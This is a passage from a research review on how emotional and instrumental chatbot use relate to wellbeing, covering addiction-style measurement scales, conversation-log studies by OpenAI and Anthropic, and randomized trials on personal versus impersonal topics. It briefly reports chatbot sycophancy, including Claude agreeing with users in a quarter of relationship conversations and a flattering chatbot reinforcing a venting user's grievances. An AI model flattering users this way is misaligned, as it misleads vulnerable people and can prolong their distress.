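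However, their measure of emotional use has its own weakness, because it could count practical use as emotional. It consists of two statements, that people use AI "to manage my feelings" and "to overcome certain difficulties". Ruth could agree with the second because she used AI to fix a broken spreadsheet.

### Measuring problematic use

Researchers have also borrowed their main measure of harm from research on older technologies. Phang and colleagues used the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale as one of four outcomes, as did the researchers who ran the accompanying 28-day trial. Sen-Chi Yu and two colleagues published the scale in 2024 after testing its 11 items on 1,040 Taiwanese adults.

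The concept of problematic chatbot use comes from the diagnosis of drug and alcohol addiction. Clinicians look for signs such as loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, failed attempts to cut down, and tolerance, which means needing more of a substance for the same effect. Researchers adapted these signs for gaming, the internet, social media and smartphones, and Yu and colleagues adapted them again for ChatGPT. The World Health Organization now recognizes gaming disorder as an official diagnosis, but not problematic chatbot use.

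Some signs of addiction mean something different when applied to chatbots. A drinker who has developed tolerance needs a third glass to feel the effect one glass used to have. In the chatbot questionnaire by Suh and colleagues, the matching item is "I progressively spend more time with AI conversational agents". Ruth would agree if she had just discovered that ChatGPT can also check her formulas. She might also agree that thoughts about it linger in her mind if she were building something with it. Other items are harder to attribute to harmless use, including losing sleep, losing interest in activities one used to enjoy, and hiding one's use from family.

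Critics object that heavy use may be purposeful and controlled. Suh and colleagues recount that, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kardefelt-Winther warned against calling frequent technology use a problem when people can control it and their lives are going fine. Víctor Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues have since made a similar argument about "ChatGPT addiction", asking for clear evidence of distress, lost control and harm. *The adaptive ecological trap* describes a related alternative to the addiction account, in which people use technology heavily to make up for something missing in their lives. On that view, if Owen lost access to the chatbot, he would still be dealing with his breakup but would have one fewer way to cope with it.

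*Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* found that students who scored higher on AI dependence were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, an unexpected result that supports the critics' caution. The researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that the questionnaire may partly pick out students who are busy with AI-assisted work.

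In the original Taiwanese sample, people with higher scores on the scale also reported more depression. This could be evidence that the scale captures more than time spent, but distressed people may simply turn to chatbots more. A total score also makes most sense if the items measure one thing. *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (Tiring and İslamoğlu, 2026) tested this on 301 adults and found that a model with a single underlying trait fitted poorly. Its fit index was 0.819, below the usual minimum of 0.90, although Tiring and İslamoğlu still judged the scale valid.

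The objection matters most when a low average score rises slightly, because the rise could come from a few people losing sleep because of a chatbot or from many people finding new uses for one.

Comparing studies is also risky because they measure problematic use differently. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* counts at least seven instruments in this field. Suh and colleagues left out the items on withdrawal and failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in their survey covered both, and added an item on becoming fully absorbed. In one study that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, "problematic use" meant plagiarism and cheating.

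### Four predictions

The ideas that carry over from social media, together with the newer work on motives, lead to four predictions.

1. Aimless use does worse than goal-directed use. People who open a chatbot with nothing in mind should end up with lower wellbeing than people who spend as long on something they had planned. This is the closest relative of the old claim about scrolling, and it starts with little support. Entertainment motives, which overlap with aimless use, did not predict later dependence among the Chinese adolescents.

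2. Companionship use does worse than instrumental use. Surveys mostly point this way. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study of Chinese students in which depression was associated with using chatbots for companionship but not for learning. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an early version of the first survey of Character.AI users, the link between companionship use and lower wellbeing was stronger among more intense users. Self-selection could explain both results.

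3. Venting does worse than problem-solving. Venting means expressing distress mainly for release and acknowledgement, and problem-solving means discussing a difficulty in order to decide what to do about it. If Owen vents every night, a sycophantic chatbot may agree each time that his ex behaved terribly. That could turn into co-rumination, in which going over a problem with a supportive partner feels close but keeps the distress alive. Active and passive use can't capture this difference, because Owen types just as much either way.

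4. Displacement occurs whatever the purpose. Even Ruth's two-minute questions might each have been a chat with a colleague. If this prediction is right, instrumental users should lose contact with people too. If only people like Owen see less of their friends, the purpose of the conversations matters more than the time they take.

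## What conversation logs show about use and wellbeing

Testing these predictions requires knowing what people do with chatbots, and surveys of social media users showed that people estimate their own habits poorly. Chatbot companies don't need to rely on such estimates because they store the conversations. In a typical log-based study, a language model answers the same set of questions about each conversation in a sample, and researchers keep only the answers, called labels.

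Three large studies of this kind came out in 2025, two on ChatGPT and one on Claude, Anthropic's general assistant. Only Phang and colleagues matched labels to a survey, so researchers have learned much more from logs about how common each use is than about how it relates to wellbeing.

### How software labels a conversation

Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab wrote 25 questions for the model to answer. Five were broad questions about loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 were about specific cues. Twelve were about the user's messages, such as whether the user seemed distressed when the chatbot was unavailable. Six were about the chatbot's replies, such as whether it called the user "honey", and two were about exchanges between them, such as whether they agreed to be boyfriend and girlfriend.

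To save computation, the software applied a narrow question to a conversation only if the answer to a related broad question was yes. Suppose Owen told ChatGPT that it was easier to talk to than his friends. That is close to an example the researchers gave for one of the narrow questions, but the software would still record a no for that question if the answer to every related broad question was no.

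Phang and colleagues checked the labels against a small set of example conversations but published no error rates. They use the labels to describe groups roughly, not to classify any one conversation precisely. That is reasonable if errors are about equally common in the groups they compare, but they may not be if one group has longer conversations. If software wrongly flags 1% of messages, and one flagged message is enough to flag a conversation, it will wrongly flag about 5% of conversations with five messages and 39% of those with fifty. For the main ChatGPT data, the model labeled each conversation as a whole, which avoids the simplest form of this problem, but a long transcript still contains more text that could lead it to mislabel the conversation.

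### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because the researchers expected speech to encourage emotional use. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. This could be because talking aloud makes people open up, or because people who want to open up choose voice. The second explanation looks more likely, because the accompanying trial randomly assigned people to voice or text and found no clear evidence that voice produced more emotional cues.

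Phang and colleagues then compared "power users" with a control group, a random sample of people who used voice mode. Anyone who was among the 1,000 heaviest senders of voice messages on a given day became a power user, and the software labelled their voice conversations from then until the end of the study. The software produced about 36 million labels for more than three million conversations in total.

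In mid-November 2024, a pop-up invited both groups to answer 11 questions about ChatGPT, and 4,076 people did (2,333 controls and 1,743 power users). The two groups gave surprisingly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. The labels differed more between the groups. Every cue was more common among power users, and a few, including pet names, were more than twice as common.

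Emotional use was also highly concentrated among a few people. The researchers ranked about 6,000 power users, who spoke mostly English, by how often each cue appeared in their conversations. For the typical person, most cues appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations. They appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people in more than half of conversations. All the power users studied were among the heaviest users of voice mode, so emotional use is probably even rarer among ordinary users. Because the ranking was separate for each cue, the people who most often sought support were not necessarily those whose conversations had the most pet names.

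This concentration makes any harm or benefit hard to find in an average. If emotional use made 5% of users lonelier by half a standard deviation and did nothing to the rest, average loneliness would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations. An effect that small would have been hard to detect even in the largest social media experiments. For this reason, Phang and colleagues recommend studying the heaviest users directly.

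They also checked whether emotional use grew over time. For power users with at least 14 days of activity, they fitted a straight line to the share of each day's conversations that contained a given cue. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group's rose. This is some evidence that heavy users' conversations don't typically become more emotional over time. But people entered the study on an unusually busy day, and if busy days also tend to be emotional ones, we would expect some decline afterwards. The analysis would also have missed any increase before that day.

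Among the roughly 400 survey respondents who spoke mostly English, those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations with the broad signs, such as loneliness and dependence. They also sought support and expressed affection more often. This suggests that the labels have some validity, but the link is less informative than it sounds because someone who considers ChatGPT a friend can be expected to talk to it like one.

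None of the survey's 11 questions measured loneliness, mood or life satisfaction. The closest were about whether people would be upset to lose access to ChatGPT and whether using it had changed their desire to be with others. The survey can therefore link emotional conversations to how people see ChatGPT, but not to their wellbeing.

### Support, advice and companionship on Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations from 13 days in April 2025. It excluded those whose main purpose was to produce content, such as blog posts and cover letters, and kept those in which people sought relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play. That left 131,484 conversations, 2.9% of the total. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

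Romantic and sexual role-play made up less than 0.1% of the conversations, which Anthropic attributes partly to training Claude to discourage it. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many people want such conversations, since those who do probably go elsewhere.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), most conversations in every category except sexual role-play also counted as advice about relationships. Some long coaching or counselling conversations turned into companionship. This overlap complicates the prediction that companionship is worse for wellbeing than other uses, because the same person often does several things in one sitting. If someone asks how to apologise to his brother and is still chatting an hour later because the flat is quiet, the conversation is both advice and companionship.

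The study also measured how users' tone changed during conversations. In conversations with at least six user messages, the model rated the user's first three and last three messages on a scale from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1). On average, people ended slightly more positive than they began. The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were rare. Anthropic calls the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but notes that the ratings cover only the language of single conversations, not lasting emotional benefits.

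The tone of a conversation could become more positive without the person feeling any better, because people usually open with the problem and end with thanks or practical details. Anthropic mentions a version of this in a footnote. The analysis also excluded conversations with fewer than six user messages, including any that people abandoned early because the replies annoyed them.

In accuracy checks that Anthropic published, three people labelled 100 conversations that users had shared with the company, and the model's labels for the type of conversation matched theirs 84.3% of the time. The tone ratings matched the accepted answers for 92.4% of film reviews labelled positive or negative, but for only 67.6% of tweets, which could also be labelled neutral.

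The 2.9% figure could be well off despite the 84.3% agreement rate, because when a category is rare, a small error rate among all the other conversations can produce many false hits. Suppose 3% of conversations are really emotional, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would report 4.6%, and about four in ten flagged conversations would be mistakes. Those rates are invented, and Anthropic's could be much better. But its 100 test conversations came from people who had sent feedback or reported bugs, so they can't show how often the software errs on ordinary conversations.

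### How common emotional use is

The third study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, came from OpenAI and a Harvard economist. Press reports differ on its sample size. *What ChatGPT Users Want* gives 1.58 million messages, drawn at random from over 1.1 million conversations. According to a summary by the United Nations University (UNU), relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%.

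OpenAI also sorted the messages by what the user wanted. In 49%, users asked for information or advice, in 40% they wanted ChatGPT to do something, and the other 11% were "expressing". OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines expressing as sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action. A user who writes that he misses his ex is expressing, but if he asks whether to text her, he is asking. The 11% is therefore a poor estimate of emotional use, because it leaves out people who ask for advice about their feelings and includes play and probably messages that only say thanks.

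Newer figures from Claude look higher. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their personal lives. This new category includes questions about money, health and careers, so the higher figure doesn't mean that emotional use doubled in a year. Only 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of the whole sample, were about relationships.

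| Platform and period | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, April 2025 | Advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or role-play | 2.9% of conversations |
| Claude, April 2025 | Companionship or role-play only | under 0.5% of conversations |
| ChatGPT, 2025 study | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages |
| ChatGPT, 2025 study | Games and role-play | 0.4% of messages |
| ChatGPT, 2025 study | Expressing | 11% of messages |
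| Claude, March–April 2026 | Asking what to do in one's personal life | about 6% of conversations, one per user |

OpenAI now regularly updates its figures on ChatGPT use. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. Because "personal" here only means unrelated to work, the trend could come from more requests for recipes or holiday plans and is not evidence that people were confiding in ChatGPT more.

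These shares don't show how many people use chatbots emotionally. If 100 people each send 100 messages a month and 1.9% of the messages are about relationships and feelings, that makes 190 messages. They could come from two people who sent 95 each, which would suggest an unusual habit in a small group. They could also come from 95 people who sent two each, which would suggest that nearly everyone does it now and then.

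Surveys count people instead, and their figures are much larger. Gizmodo contrasts the ChatGPT study with a Common Sense Media survey in which about one in three teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and relationships. The survey and the logs can both be right, because a teenager who confides in a chatbot once a month and does homework with it every day would be part of that third, but the confiding would barely show up in the logs. A small share can also represent a lot of people. More than a billion people used ChatGPT by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), so 1% of users is more than ten million people.

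### What a label leaves out

Labels often don't capture why someone is using a chatbot. If Ruth asks for help with an email because she is too anxious to discuss it with a colleague, the conversation will probably be labelled as writing. When Anthropic had the model pick out emotionally significant conversations separately, 14% of them fell outside the company's categories of emotional use. Many were requests for medical information, which the researchers had excluded as fact-finding. But someone who asks about a lump at three in the morning may want comfort at least as much as facts.

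The labels in *How People Use ChatGPT* may be less reliable. Thoughtful Technologist's critique, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, points out that the researchers tested their labels on only 149 conversations, and that the people who labelled these by hand often disagreed. If people can't agree whether a message is personal reflection, the researchers would need a clearer definition or would have to ask the users, because better software won't settle the question.

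The tone of a message is an even weaker guide to wellbeing. Anthropic instructed its model to ignore the subject of a message and rate only the feeling expressed, so "I feel such peace thinking about death" should be rated as positive. That rule makes sense for measuring tone, but the sentence is still a reason to worry about the person who wrote it.

Logs also cover only one account. If Ruth uses ChatGPT for work and a companion app in the evenings, OpenAI's records would show a purely instrumental user. They also wouldn't show whether she sees her friends, unless she mentioned it. In the 2026 study, 22% of people told Claude they had also sought support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. The true share is surely higher, since few people mention their friends when they ask for advice. Anthropic says it can't measure whom people would otherwise have asked, which a test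 of displacement would require.

Adding a survey fills some of these gaps, but only for people who answer it. Phang and colleagues showed their survey in a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, and voice mode was at first available only on phones, so people who used voice mode and never opened the website couldn't take part. Those who answered may have been unusually fond of ChatGPT or unusually unhappy with it, and the researchers can't tell which.

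### Company control of the data

Outside researchers can't repeat any of these studies, because only OpenAI and Anthropic have the conversations. The companies decide which questions to ask and which results to publish, and they have money at stake. Axios notes that more personal use could help OpenAI's advertising business. Both companies also have reason to prefer findings that emotional use is rare and harmless. Working with a university only partly solves this. In the study by Phang and colleagues, MIT researchers helped run the trial and advised on the survey questions, but OpenAI's staff analysed the logs.

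OpenAI could reply that letting outsiders read conversations would be worse, because few users would want that. OpenAI (2026) says that nobody reads private conversations to produce its regular statistics. It also says that it publishes figures only for large groups and adds a little random noise to them. These are good protections, but they make it hard to study small groups, such as the heaviest emotional users. The statistics also leave out people who declare an age under 18 and those who don't let OpenAI train its models on their data. People who tell a chatbot their secrets may be especially likely to opt out of training.

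OpenAI could add that it released the prompts behind its labels and helped to publish an unflattering link between very heavy use and signs of dependence. Anthropic could similarly point out that it published its prompts and agreement rates, and acknowledged that it had not studied emotional dependence. In 2026 it reported that Claude had been sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. However, Anthropic said in the same article that a newer model had halved the rate for relationships, so reporting the problem also helped to advertise an improvement.

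These replies make it less likely that the companies are hiding something behind the published figures, but they don't remove the problem. Outsiders can try the prompts on other conversations, but they can't check the labels on the conversations the companies studied, and they don't know what the companies chose not to publish. Researchers can instead study chat histories that users donate, as some Character.AI users have, though few people agree to donate and those who do are unlikely to be typical.

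The companies could also run a much more informative study with the tools they already have. OpenAI could have included a short loneliness questionnaire, such as the one in the accompanying trial, in its ChatGPT pop-up and surveyed the same people again a few months later. Phang and colleagues argue that users should have to opt in to experiments on their emotional wellbeing, and a voluntary survey would meet that standard. It could show whether people who turn to ChatGPT for company become lonelier than people who started out equally lonely but use it for spreadsheets, though it would not prove that any use causes loneliness.

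## Trials that assigned personal or impersonal conversations

Logs can show that one person talks to ChatGPT about a breakup while another uses it for reports, but not how either would feel if they swapped. Researchers can get closer to an answer by randomly assigning people to personal or impersonal topics, which rules out self-selection.

Two large trials published in 2025 assigned people to have personal or impersonal conversations with a chatbot. Both lasted four weeks and required only a few minutes of conversation at a time. They found that the topic had little or no effect on loneliness or emotional health, although personal topics made people more willing to take their problems to a chatbot again.

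### Three topics and three kinds of chatbot

Besides the personal and non-personal prompts, the trial by Fang and colleagues had a third topic condition, in which people could talk about anything. The researchers combined each topic condition with text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, making nine groups of about 109 people each.

The researchers asked for five minutes of conversation a day, and participants averaged about that. The total over 28 days was a little more than two hours, which a heavy user might spend in one evening.

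According to OpenAI, both participants and the chatbot expressed more emotion in the personal conversations than in the non-personal ones. So if the topics had no effect on wellbeing, it wasn't because the prompts failed to change the conversations.

### The March and October versions

Fang and colleagues published two versions of their results, which differ on whether the topic mattered. In March 2025 they reported that people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people assigned open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. OpenAI's summary of the findings had the heading "Conversation types impact well-being differently".

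The October 2025 revision reported no significant effect of any assigned condition on loneliness, social contact, emotional dependence or problematic use. The participants were the same, and the main change was to the statistical model Fang and colleagues used to compare the groups.

The March model adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot per day, while the October model adjusted only for the person's starting score, age and gender. The assigned topic can affect daily use but not age. Suppose personal prompts got most people talking for longer than questions about history did. Comparing people with equal minutes would then mean comparing a typical member of the personal group with an unusually talkative member of the history group, which partly undoes the random assignment. The October results are therefore a better guide to the topics' effects.

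The October figures still show slight signs of the earlier pattern. Compared with the open-ended group, the personal group scored 0.09 lower on dependence (p = 0.05) and 0.04 lower on problematic use (p = 0.04). If these are points on the original scales, the dependence difference is equivalent to one person in eleven scoring a full point lower and everyone else scoring the same.

But results like these could have arisen by chance, because the trial compared two topics and two voices with a baseline condition on four outcomes each, which takes 16 tests. Even if no condition had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be roughly even. After Fang and colleagues corrected for this, neither difference was significant. The supposed increase in loneliness, the more worrying part of the March result, was not significant at all in the October analysis.

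However, the trial had only about 327 people per topic, so it could easily have missed a standardised effect of 0.1. It is better evidence against effects of 0.3 or more, at least from chatting for a few minutes a day over a month.

### Heavier users did worse

The October version did report one consistent pattern: participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever topic and chatbot they had been given. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the topic and the kind of chatbot, but participants decided for themselves how far to go beyond five minutes. The trial is therefore no stronger than a panel survey as evidence that heavy use is harmful.

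Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't account for events during the month, such as a breakup, that could have increased both use and loneliness. Use and dependence could also be linked because people who are growing attached to a chatbot use it more, whether or not use also increases dependence.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially drawn to it had higher dependence and problematic use. This finding has the same weakness, since the researchers didn't assign people to different levels of trust or attraction. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for instance by asking some people to use a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for forty.

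### Emotional topics or policy debates

The other trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), was about twice as large. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the census on basic characteristics, and randomly assigned each person to one of two topics, either emotional and personal matters or UK policy. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

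Kirk and colleagues also varied how relationship-seeking the chatbot was. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had its own experiences and shows an interest in getting to know the user. They controlled this with a steering vector, an adjustment to the numbers a language model computes internally while it writes. Adding the vector made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They made five versions this way. The most appealing version was halfway between the neutral setting and the warmest, and the warmest version put some people off.

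A separate group of 1,506 people, from the same pool of volunteers, had one conversation and came back a month later. This group is useful because it had almost no exposure to the study's chatbot. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the month-long trial or the single conversation, so comparisons between the two groups are less reliable than comparisons within either.

The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta that was much smaller than the leading commercial models even at the time of the trial. A model that was better at conversation might have held people's interest longer or given more useful advice about their problems.

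### What emotional topics did to liking and reliance

After every conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was. Once a week, they answered questions about their attachment to it. The table gives the average difference between the groups on scales from 0 to 100. Positive numbers mean the emotional group scored higher.

| Outcome | Emotional topics minus policy debates |
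|---|---|
| Engaging | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +2.1 |
| Helpful | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +6.7 |
| Seeing the chatbot as more of a friend than a tool | +5.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +7.5 |

The differences between the groups changed over the month. After the first conversation, the emotional group rated the chatbot 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than the policy group did. These leads then shrank by about 0.2 points with every session. At that rate, the lead in engagement would have disappeared by about the thirteenth session and the lead in likeability by about the twentieth. The emotional group also rated the chatbot less helpful than the policy group did, and this gap widened. One possible reason is that advice about the same personal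 problem, such as a difficult mother, soon becomes repetitive, while a chatbot can say something new about housing or taxes every day.

While the chatbot's advantage in appeal was disappearing, the gap in reliance between the groups grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and the gap in comfort with sharing personal information more than doubled, from 4.2 to 9.3.

These differences are large compared with the others in the table, but the questions made higher scores more likely in the emotional group. Reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acting on its advice, or using information it had given. Someone who talks about a quarrel with a brother can act on the advice they get, while someone who debates immigration policy usually has nothing to act on. Similarly, people who had no reason to tell the chatbot anything personal had less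 opportunity to become comfortable doing so. Some of the gap therefore comes from the assigned topics, and not all of it is a sign of unhealthy attachment, since taking good advice is a benefit.

### Wanting more of a chatbot while liking it less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette and then barely enjoy it. Kirk and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting can also separate with chatbots. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the conversations, and wanting mainly by how sad people felt when the conversations ended.

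The split was clearest for the chatbot's manner. In the first session, people found the warmer, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the advantage was only 4 points. Averaged over the month, people with the warmer versions were also about 6 points sadder at parting, and their sadness grew faster. Feelings of being understood declined in every condition, and faster with the warmer versions, whereas a friendship can become closer as it loses its novelty.

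Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Some may have been sorry that the study or a pleasant routine was ending. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once. The goodbyes are more convincing evidence than questionnaire answers because they took some effort, but participants may also have said goodbye out of politeness.

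The evidence of a split between liking and wanting is weaker for conversation topic. Emotional topics lost their initial appeal, and people who discussed them became more interested in AI companionship. But Kirk and colleagues do not list sadness at parting, their main measure of wanting, among the outcomes that emotional topics increased on average.

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which they describe as a sign of dependency forming. The 23% figure alone does not support that description, because wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both by chance.

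The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues estimated that one additional person would show the pattern for every 23 assigned to emotional topics instead of policy debates, or about four in a hundred. The estimate was one additional person in every 11 when they compared people who had both emotional topics and a relationship-seeking chatbot with people who had neither. Companionship use normally combines the two, so the second figure may be closer to what happens on companion apps. They tested only for an increase, which makes statistical significance easier to reach, but the result for topic (p = 0.015) would also have been significant in a standard two-sided test.

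Wanting something more while liking it less is worrying if it lasts, because people would keep returning to conversations they no longer enjoy much. Four weeks is too short to tell whether it lasts. The trial also ended everyone's access to the chatbot, so it couldn't show whether people with this pattern would have kept using it.

### Emotional and social health after a month

Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires before and after the month. They combined the answers on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into an emotional health score, and the answers on loneliness and social connection into a social health score.

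People who had discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who had debated policy. The difference remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.11. This is a tiny effect for an individual. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the policy group would have the better score about 52% of the time. The effect is similar in size to the benefit of leaving Facebook for six weeks in the 2020 experiment, although the two studies used different questionnaires. The researchers report no corresponding difference in social health.

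The chatbot's manner had no detectable effect on either score. Relationship-seeking versions put people in a slightly better mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. That is a good reason not to judge a chatbot's effect on wellbeing by how people feel right after using it.

The group that had only one conversation helps show whether emotional conversations made people worse or policy debates made them better. A month later, the emotional group's scores were almost the same as that group's (a difference of 0.01). The policy group's scores were higher by a reported 0.09, but the range printed with that estimate, 0.08 to 0.25, doesn't fit it, so the exact size of the difference is unclear. Kirk and colleagues conclude that emotional conversations do not directly harm people but may carry an opportunity cost, meaning that people miss out on something better.

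That interpretation fits the numbers, but it depends on the comparison that was not randomised. People who sign up for 20 conversations may differ from those who sign up for one, for instance in how much free time they have, and adjusting for their initial scores wouldn't remove every difference. It is also unclear why debating policy with a chatbot would improve anyone's emotional health. Perhaps people enjoyed learning something, or the debates distracted them from their troubles.

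The random comparison is still evidence that, for ordinary adults who talk to a chatbot for a few minutes a day, a month of personal topics is unlikely to lower average emotional health by much more than a tenth of a standard deviation compared with political ones. The researchers warn that vulnerable users may respond differently.

### Policy debate as a stand-in for instrumental use

Neither trial compared emotional use with the way Ruth uses ChatGPT, which is to draft a report. Participants who debated energy policy for ten minutes didn't produce any work they could hand in. Many of the non-personal prompts in the trial by Fang and colleagues had the same limitation, because discussing how historical events shaped technology is more like casual conversation than work.

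Policy debate is a reasonable control for isolating how discussing their own lives with a chatbot affects people, because it removes most of the personal content while keeping the chatbot and the length of the conversation the same. But it leaves out most of the ways instrumental use might affect wellbeing, such as saving time, finishing a dreaded task, or no longer asking a colleague for help.

We can't tell which way this biases the results. If finishing a report improves people's mood more than a debate does, the true gap between emotional and instrumental use is larger than 0.06. If handing over their work makes people feel less capable, the gap might be smaller or even reversed. Politics is also an unusual impersonal topic, since some people find it absorbing and others infuriating. In a fairer control group, people would use the chatbot to finish a real task from their own day, such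 as an email or a recipe.

Emotional topics are an equally imperfect stand-in for companionship use, because participants could discuss their feelings every day without wanting the chatbot's company. The trials are therefore at best indirect tests of the prediction that companionship use is worse for wellbeing than instrumental use.

### Assigned topics and chosen uses

Unlike Owen, who turns to ChatGPT at two in the morning because he can't sleep, a trial participant uses it because the study requires it and may be in a good mood at the time. If a chatbot's main benefit is relief at bad moments, a trial with a daily schedule will mostly miss it. The trial will also miss most of the harm if the danger is that people turn to a chatbot at those moments instead of a friend.

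Trial participants also differ from people who choose to have emotional conversations with chatbots. Before the trial by Kirk and colleagues began, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and only 4% did so daily. Most people in the emotional group were therefore having conversations they would probably not have started themselves.

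There is direct evidence that choice affects at least how people judge a conversation. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human. They then assigned each person an AI or human partner at random, regardless of preference. After five minutes of texting, AI support got better ratings than human support only among people who had wanted the AI.

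Shi and colleagues assigned the partner, not the topic, and ratings of a five-minute chat are weak evidence about wellbeing. But if something similar applies to topics, the emotional group's average combines people who welcomed the conversations with people who put up with them. Those who seek out emotional conversations might benefit more than the average. They might also be harmed more, because they would probably talk for longer and have fewer people to turn to.

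*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, by Fréget, Reshef and Senik, gives the full report of the French experiment that Osmonbekov described. The experiment assigned one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice, while the other group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier and reported more depressive feelings and lower life satisfaction. This trial is a better test than the other two of whether starting such conversations is good for people. But it can't show whether the personal topic was responsible, because no group had daily conversations about something impersonal.

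The trials' results are most consistent on what people want afterwards. Shi and colleagues reanalysed data from the 981 participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues. They found that people's preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. The emotional group in the British trial also became more interested in AI companionship, but a single conversation had no significant effect of this kind a month later.

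Familiarity may explain part of this. Someone who has never told a chatbot about a bad day may expect it to be awkward, then learn after 20 attempts that it isn't. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were interested in and answered accordingly. A stated preference also doesn't necessarily change behaviour. In the October analysis by Fang and colleagues, people assigned personal topics did not have significantly less contact with friends and family at the end of the month.

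## Companionship use over minutes and weeks

Some studies look at companionship use directly, instead of assigning personal topics. They measured different outcomes over different periods and compared chatbots with different alternatives, so their findings could all be correct even though they seem to conflict. People often feel better straight after talking to a chatbot. Trials lasting two or three weeks have found no clear effect on loneliness, and people who use chatbots mainly for company report lower wellbeing than other users.

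### Single conversations

The most favourable results come from single conversations. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, Moen (2026) summarises experiments in which people's loneliness fell by a similar amount whether they chatted briefly with an AI companion or a human. Moen was writing for an app company, but Ruo-Ning Li, whose own two-week experiment found no lasting benefit, also told the news site 404 Media that people do score better on loneliness or connection right after a chatbot conversation.

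In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured happiness instead. They gave people emotional topics, such as gratitude, guilt or a time when they had felt depressed. In one group, 334 people discussed three topics with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, spending about five minutes on each topic. Another 193 wrote about the same kinds of topics on their own, spending about a minute on each. After every topic, participants rated their happiness at that moment from 0 to 100.

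People were happier after the chatbot conversations than after journaling. The reported test result implies a gap of about half a standard deviation, which is large compared with most effects in this field. The chatbot's advantage was about 7 points greater for negative topics than for positive ones.

In a study by Heffner and colleagues, the chatbot was usually more positive than the user. As conversations went on, users' messages became more positive on negative topics and slightly less positive on positive ones, moving towards neutral in both cases. Heffner and colleagues think that users gradually adopted the chatbot's tone, but the same shift could occur whoever was replying, because people often write something less gloomy after describing a very bad day. The shift was stronger on negative topics, though, so the chatbot's tone may still have contributed.

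The researchers also propose that happiness depends on surprises in tone. They compared the tone of each message a user wrote with an expected tone, which was neutral for the first message and the tone of the first message for all later ones. People whose messages were more positive than expected ended up happier. A model fitted to the conversations also predicted how happy people felt after journaling (a correlation of 0.47). However, the researchers didn't ask participants what tone they expected, so the result may only mean that people who write more cheerful messages feel happier.

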